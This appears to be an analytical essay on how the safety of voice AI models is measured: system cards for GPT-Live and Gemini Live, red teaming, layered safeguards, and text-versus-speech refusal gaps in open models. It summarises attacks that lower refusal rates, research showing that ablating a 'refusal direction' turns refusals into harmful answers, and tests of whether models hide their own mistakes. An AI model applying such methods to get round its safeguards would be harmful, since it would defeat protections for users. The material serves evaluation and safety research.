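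OpenAI's choice of prompts also favours the new model. The company built the real-prompt set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not yet handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to be weakest. Suppose two models each mishandle 10 of every 1,000 requests, but different ones. On a test made from the older model's 10 failures and 10 requests that both handle well, the older model would score 0.50 and the newer one 1.00, although they are equally safe in ordinary use. Some of GPT-Live's large gains may come from this effect. Its emotional reliance score fell despite the effect, which is a reason to take the fall more seriously than its size suggests.

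For the same reason, neither set shows how often GPT-Live gives an unsafe reply in ordinary use. The 0.97 for illicit behaviour does not mean that 3% of such requests succeed, or that 3% of all conversations are unsafe. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of conversations, or weights for how common each kind of request is. In its card for the text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes such "worst case" tests from online measurements, which track how common a problem is among real users. OpenAI can make these measurements for GPT-Live too, but the GPT-Live card includes none.

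The GPT-Live card also has no score for needless refusals, which the GPT-4o card reported. A model that refused every request about drugs, including the question about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure drug, could score well on illicit behaviour. The rise from 0.63 to 0.97 may reflect better judgement, more frequent refusals or both.

### Red teaming GPT-Live, and its October successor

OpenAI's red teamers tested the GPT-Live models without system-level safeguards, so the behavior they observed came from the models themselves. They started with a version that had no safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The card describes the team as internal and external, while OpenAI's launch announcement mentions only internal experts.

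The early rounds of testing led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-Live's responses to tests of voice cloning and impersonation complied with OpenAI's policies from the start. GPT-4o had needed a classifier to stop it from imitating users, so either GPT-Live was less prone to this or the testers were testing for other kinds of impersonation. OpenAI concludes that its fixes were robust, but does not publish the number of testers or the share of attacks that succeeded in each round. Those shares would show how much of GPT-Live's safe behaviour came from safety training.

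The July results are for models that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, a Belarusian news report on the release, the October models generally match their predecessors on safety but do worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI plans to look into the causes. The report gives no figures and does not specify which prompts revealed the declines, but a second reported decline in emotional reliance makes it harder to dismiss the first as chance.

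kv.by reports that OpenAI also tested whether the October models hide their own mistakes. In programming tasks, the full-size model admitted problems more often than its predecessor, and the smaller one slightly less often. With internet access switched off, the smaller model improved and the larger one got worse. OpenAI ran these tests without the public versions' safeguards, so these results too apply to the models rather than the product.

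### What Google discloses about Gemini's live audio

Google publishes much less about safety. In their announcement of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Wu and Ding refer readers to the model card for more on safety. In that card, published in March 2026, Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for the base model, Gemini 3 Pro, for known limitations, risks and mitigations.

Google DeepMind lists six kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. It reports automated and human evaluations, red teaming and reviews before release. It gives performance scores on three audio benchmarks, including 95.9% on a test of reasoning about speech, but no safety scores.

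The card also doesn't specify whether the safety tests used speech or text, or whether filters were running. It doesn't cover voice imitation, noise and interruptions, or emotional reliance. Readers therefore can't tell whether Flash Live is more or less safe than GPT-Live or the Gemini model before it.

For the most severe risks, Google relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not reach the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Google considers Flash Live unlikely to reach them either because it is less capable. OpenAI similarly skips tests of AI self-improvement for GPT-Live because the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This inference is reasonable for abilities, since a weaker model probably can't do what a stronger one can't, but it does not work for refusals, because a weaker model may well answer a request that a stronger one declines.

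A later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), covers translation and transcription rather than conversation. It also has no safety scores, but it describes some faults specific to audio. For example, the translated voice can change after a long pause, and a session with several speakers can get stuck on one voice. The first fault resembles the one OpenAI's voice classifier is meant to stop, but Google presents it as a quality limitation and does not mention a classifier.

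### What an outside tester observes

A person who talks to GPT-Live encounters several safeguards at once:

| Layer | How it acts | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| The voice model's training | The model declines or changes the subject | A spoken refusal |
| Live checks on input and output | The system steers or interrupts the reply, plays a safety message or ends the conversation | A reply that breaks off, or a helpline on screen |
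| The delegated text model's training and safeguards | The text model declines, or leaves something out of its answer | A refusal or a cautious answer, perhaps after a wait |
| Account-level measures | OpenAI monitors for abuse and may notify a teenager's parents | Worse service after repeated abuse, or nothing at all |

The text model's safeguards were designed for a different product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes one of the text models behind GPT-Live at launch. Its topics include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and simulated conversations about mental health. Written tests of this model are relevant to answers the voice model delegates to it, but they provide little evidence about what the voice model does on its own.

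A simple formula shows how the first three layers combine. Let *d* be the share of requests that GPT-Live delegates, *v* the rate of unsafe replies when the voice model answers alone, *t* the rate for delegated answers, and *c* the share of unsafe replies that the live checks stop. The rate that users experience is then

*u* = [(1 − *d*)*v* + *dt*](1 − *c*)

Suppose GPT-Live delegates 60% of a tester's requests, *v* is 10%, *t* is 1%, and the checks stop half of the unsafe replies. The tester would measure (4% + 0.6%) × 0.5 = 2.3%. A voice model with no delegation or checks would produce the same result if its own rate were 2.3%, less than a quarter of *v*. If an update then reduced delegation to 30%, the measured rate would rise to about 3.7%, even with no change to either model's safety training or the checks. The formula is a simplification, because the checks may catch some kinds of reply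 more easily than others.

OpenAI's own GPT-Live scores combine layers too, because delegation was on, and the card doesn't state whether the live checks were running.

A tester can sometimes tell which safety layer acted from the way a reply fails. If a reply stops mid-sentence and a safety message follows, it probably triggered a live check. But if the system steers the reply without interrupting it, the result may sound exactly like a refusal the model learned in training.

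Whether a safeguard triggers can also depend on the account. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* describes tests by Common Sense Media, an organisation that assesses media and technology for families. Its testers used new teenage accounts to talk to ChatGPT for up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, and the parents linked to those accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of such conversations. A tester who uses only new accounts could therefore conclude that the alerts do not exist.

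Most outside evaluators test the API, where the safeguards may differ from those in the app. Transluce needed special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study these differences for its mental health evaluation. Without that access, a researcher who finds that GPT-Live-1 answers a harmful request through the API cannot assume that ChatGPT would too.

People who download Moshi or Qwen2.5-Omni get only the trained model and must add any filters themselves. The closest equivalent for GPT-Live is the version the red teamers attacked. Researchers who compared an open model with the finished ChatGPT product would credit the closed model's training with the effects of its filters, text model and account-level measures.

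## Whether findings about refusal in open voice models carry over

Most open voice models start from a text backbone. If its developer had already trained the backbone to refuse harmful requests, the voice model might keep those refusals, but adding audio can undermine them in two ways. Training on speech may weaken the refusals, so the model also refuses fewer written requests. Or the refusals may survive but speech may fail to trigger them, so the model refuses a written request but complies with the same request spoken aloud. These problems resemble the forgetting and misalignment that Cuervo and colleagues measured with harmless questions. To tell the two problems apart, a researcher has to give the model the same request in both forms.

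### What developers report about safety training

Défossez and colleagues at Kyutai trained Moshi to refuse some requests by generating conversations in which a user asks unethical or sexually explicit questions and Moshi refuses, then converting them to speech. They varied the user's voice and added noise, echo and volume changes to the user's side, so Moshi learned to refuse under imperfect conditions. They don't say how many of these conversations they used. For Helium, Moshi's text backbone, they describe only general pre-training on text before the audio training began. Moshi's refusals therefore probably come mostly from the spoken examples, whereas voice models usually inherit refusals from their text backbone.

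The training had limited success. Moshi scored 83.05 on a safety benchmark called ALERT, compared with 88.11 for the text model Falcon and 99.18 for GPT-4 (higher is safer), according to Scaleway, a cloud company that hosts Moshi. MoshiRAG, a later version that retrieves information from a separate system, had "a few safeguards" in its training, according to its Hugging Face download page, *moshika rag candle bf16*. The page ranks MoshiRAG in the middle of existing models for toxic text and warns that its safety also depends on the system it consults. GPT-Live's safety likewise depends on the system it consults when it delegates.

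The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* does not mention safety in its account of the final training stages. Alibaba did train the Talker to prefer outputs with fewer mispronunciations and misplaced pauses. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* doesn't describe a safety stage either. It says the model started from a "pre-trained" Qwen2.5, which may mean the version before any safety training. However, Moonshot AI took questions and answers from ten public text collections and converted the questions to speech. If those collections contain refusals, Kimi-Audio received spoken safety training that its report does not label as such.

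Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni refuse nearly all plainly harmful spoken requests. On the spoken version of AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, Moonshot AI measured refusal rates of 100% for Kimi-Audio, 99.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 88.1% for GLM-4-Voice, and only 65.8% for Step-Audio-chat, which has 130 billion parameters. So a report that doesn't mention safety training is weak evidence that a model lacks refusals, and a larger model doesn't necessarily refuse more.

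### The same request in writing and in speech

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that speech did little to weaken audio models' safeguards against plainly harmful requests, whereas some earlier red teaming had found that speech weakened the safeguards of such models. The benchmark presented each request as text, as clean synthetic speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds, in English and Chinese. The open models were Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, and the closed ones were GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

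Every open model refused more than 91% of these requests, so its refusal rates in text and speech could differ by at most nine points. GPT-4o-Audio also refused more than 91% in speech. It has no text score in this study, but in OpenAI's tests GPT-4o's text and speech scores differed by no more than two points. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the requests in written English and 92.1% in clean speech.

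Open models also differ in whether spoken or written prompts lead to more toxic answers. According to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Alibaba's Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to written ones. Both differences were small.

Attacks lowered refusal rates for both written and spoken requests. Under the most effective attacks in *VoxSafeBench*, most models refused fewer than 15% of written requests and somewhat more of the spoken ones. Wang and colleagues observed that the models wrote longer, more detailed unsafe answers to text and more often gave a short refusal to speech. Part of this difference may come from the models' weaker understanding of complicated spoken requests. A closed model that understands speech better could lack that protection, so the open models' resistance to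 spoken attacks is not a reliable guide to its own.

The results were very different for requests to repeat, format or save private data such as passwords and card numbers. The table gives the share that each model refused, with English and Chinese combined:

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 30.7% | 33.2% | 30.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.5% | 23.1% | 21.1% |
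| Qwen3-Omni | 27.2% | 29.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.9% | 21.1% | 16.2% |

The open models refuse these requests at almost the same rate in speech as in writing, but they refuse few of them in writing, so the rate has little room to fall. Gemini 3 Pro refuses three quarters in writing and only about a fifth in speech. Testing only the open models would have missed this gap, the largest in the study. These figures do not describe Gemini Live, which now runs on Gemini 4 Live.

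Wang and colleagues also tested requests that are harmless in themselves but call for caution because of who is speaking, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. They told the models in advance that the speaker and the surroundings might matter. GPT-4o-Audio answered all the child-voice requests as if an adult had asked. Kimi-Audio and the standard version of Qwen3-Omni took the child's voice into account in fewer than 1% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 39.5%. The researchers also gave three text models the same requests with a written note that the speaker was a child, and the safest of these models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

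This failure appears in both open and closed models, and we would expect it if refusals depend mainly on words. The cause may still differ, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to behave the same way for different voices. That training could have discouraged it from treating a child differently even if it recognised the child's voice.

### The refusal direction inside open models

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, investigated where spoken refusals come from in five open models. They took 588 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on a related subject, and had a synthesiser read all of them. At each layer they studied, they defined a direction from the average activations *μ*:

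*r* = (*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)) / ‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)‖

To see whether a model depends on this direction, they changed it and measured how the model was about to begin its reply. Refusals usually open with words such as "I'm sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure". The refusal margin is

*G* = log(*P*(refusal opening) / *P*(compliant opening))

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin for harmful spoken requests was 6.85, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. Removing *r* at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin to −0.25, which made the two openings almost equally likely. Removing the corresponding direction at the point where audio enters the language model changed the margin by only 0.01. In the other four models, the largest effects also came from layers of the language model.

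When Foo and Lee instead added the direction *r* to the activations for harmless spoken requests, the margin rose by 7.24, which multiplies the odds of opening with a refusal by about 1,400. Adding a random direction lowered the margin by 0.24. These figures cover only the first token, so they do not show how many harmless requests the model would refuse.

They also computed the direction from written requests, which bypass the audio encoder. Removing this text-derived direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech-derived one. So the direction linked to refusal in the text backbone is also active for spoken requests. But the two directions are not identical. They have a cosine similarity of 0.76, and the speech-derived direction had only 73% of the text-derived one's effect on written requests.

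The direction *r* partly captures the form of the requests as well as their harmfulness, because the harmful requests were natural commands while the harmless ones followed templates. With naturally worded harmless requests, removing the direction lowered the margin by only 1.79, a quarter of the original effect. *SARSteer* (2025), which develops a way to strengthen refusals in audio models, pairs harmful and safe requests that differ in as few words as possible. Repeating Foo and Lee's experiment with such pairs would reduce the influence of form on *r*.

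Foo and Lee's recordings were also word-for-word readings of written text. A model that internally converts speech to something like text could apply its text refusals to such recordings without having learned anything specific to speech. Foo and Lee reworded 47 requests to check whether shared wording explained the result, and the effect was still 75% as large. However, a model could also convert the reworded requests to text internally, and Foo and Lee did not test human recordings.

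The five models differ in how often they refuse and in how far their replies depend on the direction:

| Model | Text backbone | Harmful spoken requests refused | Refusals that became harmful answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5 | 68% | 24% |
| Voxtral-Mini | Ministral | 60% | 49% |
| Ultravox | Llama 3.1 | 83% | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 87% | 0% |

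The last column shows why measuring the first token is not enough. Removing the refusal direction changed the margin considerably in every model, yet DeSTA2.5 never gave a harmful answer to a request it had previously refused. A closed model could likewise have a readable refusal direction even if its replies don't depend on that direction alone.

The refusal rates also show that a backbone does not determine how a voice model behaves. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 share a backbone, but their refusal rates differ by 32 points. LLaMA-Omni, which uses Llama 3.1 like Ultravox and DeSTA2.5, refused so little that Foo and Lee excluded it. The way its developers added speech probably explains this, but without tests of the same requests in writing, one can't tell whether LLaMA-Omni lost its tendency to refuse or spoken requests failed to trigger it.

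All five models attach an audio front end to a text model that had already been safety-trained. The results are therefore most relevant to closed models built the same way. The same pattern appeared in three backbone families, so such a model probably also relies on its language model to refuse spoken requests. The results are much weaker evidence about models trained natively on audio, or about Moshi, which learned to refuse from spoken examples.

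### Two explanations for a gap

A model may refuse a request in writing but answer it in speech because its developer didn't train it on enough spoken examples of such requests. In that case, the gap should be smaller in a closed system whose developer used enough of them. The model may instead represent speech in a way that activates its refusals only weakly. Spoken safety training could then teach it to refuse familiar requests, while unfamiliar ones still activate refusals only weakly.

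With an open model, a researcher could look for the second cause directly. They would collect requests that the model refuses in writing but not in speech, and measure how far its activations extend along the refusal direction in each form. If the value is lower for speech, they could raise it to the written level and see whether the model then refuses the spoken requests. If the values are equal, the cause must lie elsewhere. Qwen2.5-Omni is unsuitable because it refused every spoken request in Foo and Lee's test. Audio Flamingo 3, which failed to refuse about a third of them, would be a better subject.

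*SARSteer* suggests that the answer may differ between models. On Qwen2-Audio, steering computed from speech activations failed, so the method derives its steering from text. As described earlier, that model's representations of speech and text are only weakly similar.

Outsiders have to compare replies. For each kind of request *k* and recording condition *a*, such as speaking rate or background noise, they can calculate

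gap(*k*, *a*) = share refused in text(*k*) − share refused in speech(*k*, *a*)

If missing training causes the gap, its size should depend mainly on the kind of request. A gap caused by how the model represents speech should vary mainly with the recording and appear across many kinds of request. In that case, harmless questions recorded under the same conditions should also get worse answers.

Gemini 3 Pro's results fit missing training better. Its gap was about −10 points for plainly harmful requests and 55 points for private data. Switching from clean to varied speech widened the private-data gap by only another 5 points. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 98.0% of the spoken English items as sensitive but still revealed the data in 88.8% of them, which suggests that the problem is not that spoken passwords and card numbers are unusually hard to represent. These results don't prove that Google left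 such requests out of its spoken safety training, which it has not described in enough detail to check.

A developer might have trained refusals only on calm, clearly recorded voices. Missing training would then also make the gap vary with the recording, which weakens the comparison. The harmless questions can help separate the causes, because a lack of safety examples should not affect them. If an angry voice lowers refusals but does not change the accuracy of harmless answers, missing training remains the more likely cause.

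Outsiders can't calculate this gap for GPT-Live because its voice model has no text version, but they can keep the words of a request fixed and vary the recording. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) does this by presenting the same requests in six emotional tones to open and proprietary models. A similar test of GPT-Live would have to use requests that it does not delegate.

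### How filters hide the answer

A filter that ends the call can make both explanations look wrong. Suppose a voice model complies with 4% of harmful requests in writing and 20% in speech, and a filter stops 95% of the unsafe replies in both forms. A tester would see unsafe replies to 0.2% of the written requests and 1% of the spoken ones. With 500 requests in each form, that is about one unsafe reply in writing and five in speech, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The model would still have a 16-point gap, which would matter whenever the filter failed or a developer used the model without the filter.

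If the filter acts after the reply has started, the first words can help show whether the model was complying. A reply that begins "Sure, first you" and then breaks off probably came from a model that was complying. In Foo and Lee's check on Qwen2.5-Omni, the first token indicated the right outcome for 81% of 180 replies, and for 97% of those with a strong refusal margin in either direction. The first words are weaker evidence for GPT-Live, which may say something agreeable while it waits for the text model.

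If the call ends before the model speaks, the recording contains no evidence of what the model would have done. A tester should count that call as unknown, not as a refusal. OpenAI could avoid the problem by running matched tests with its system-level safeguards switched off.
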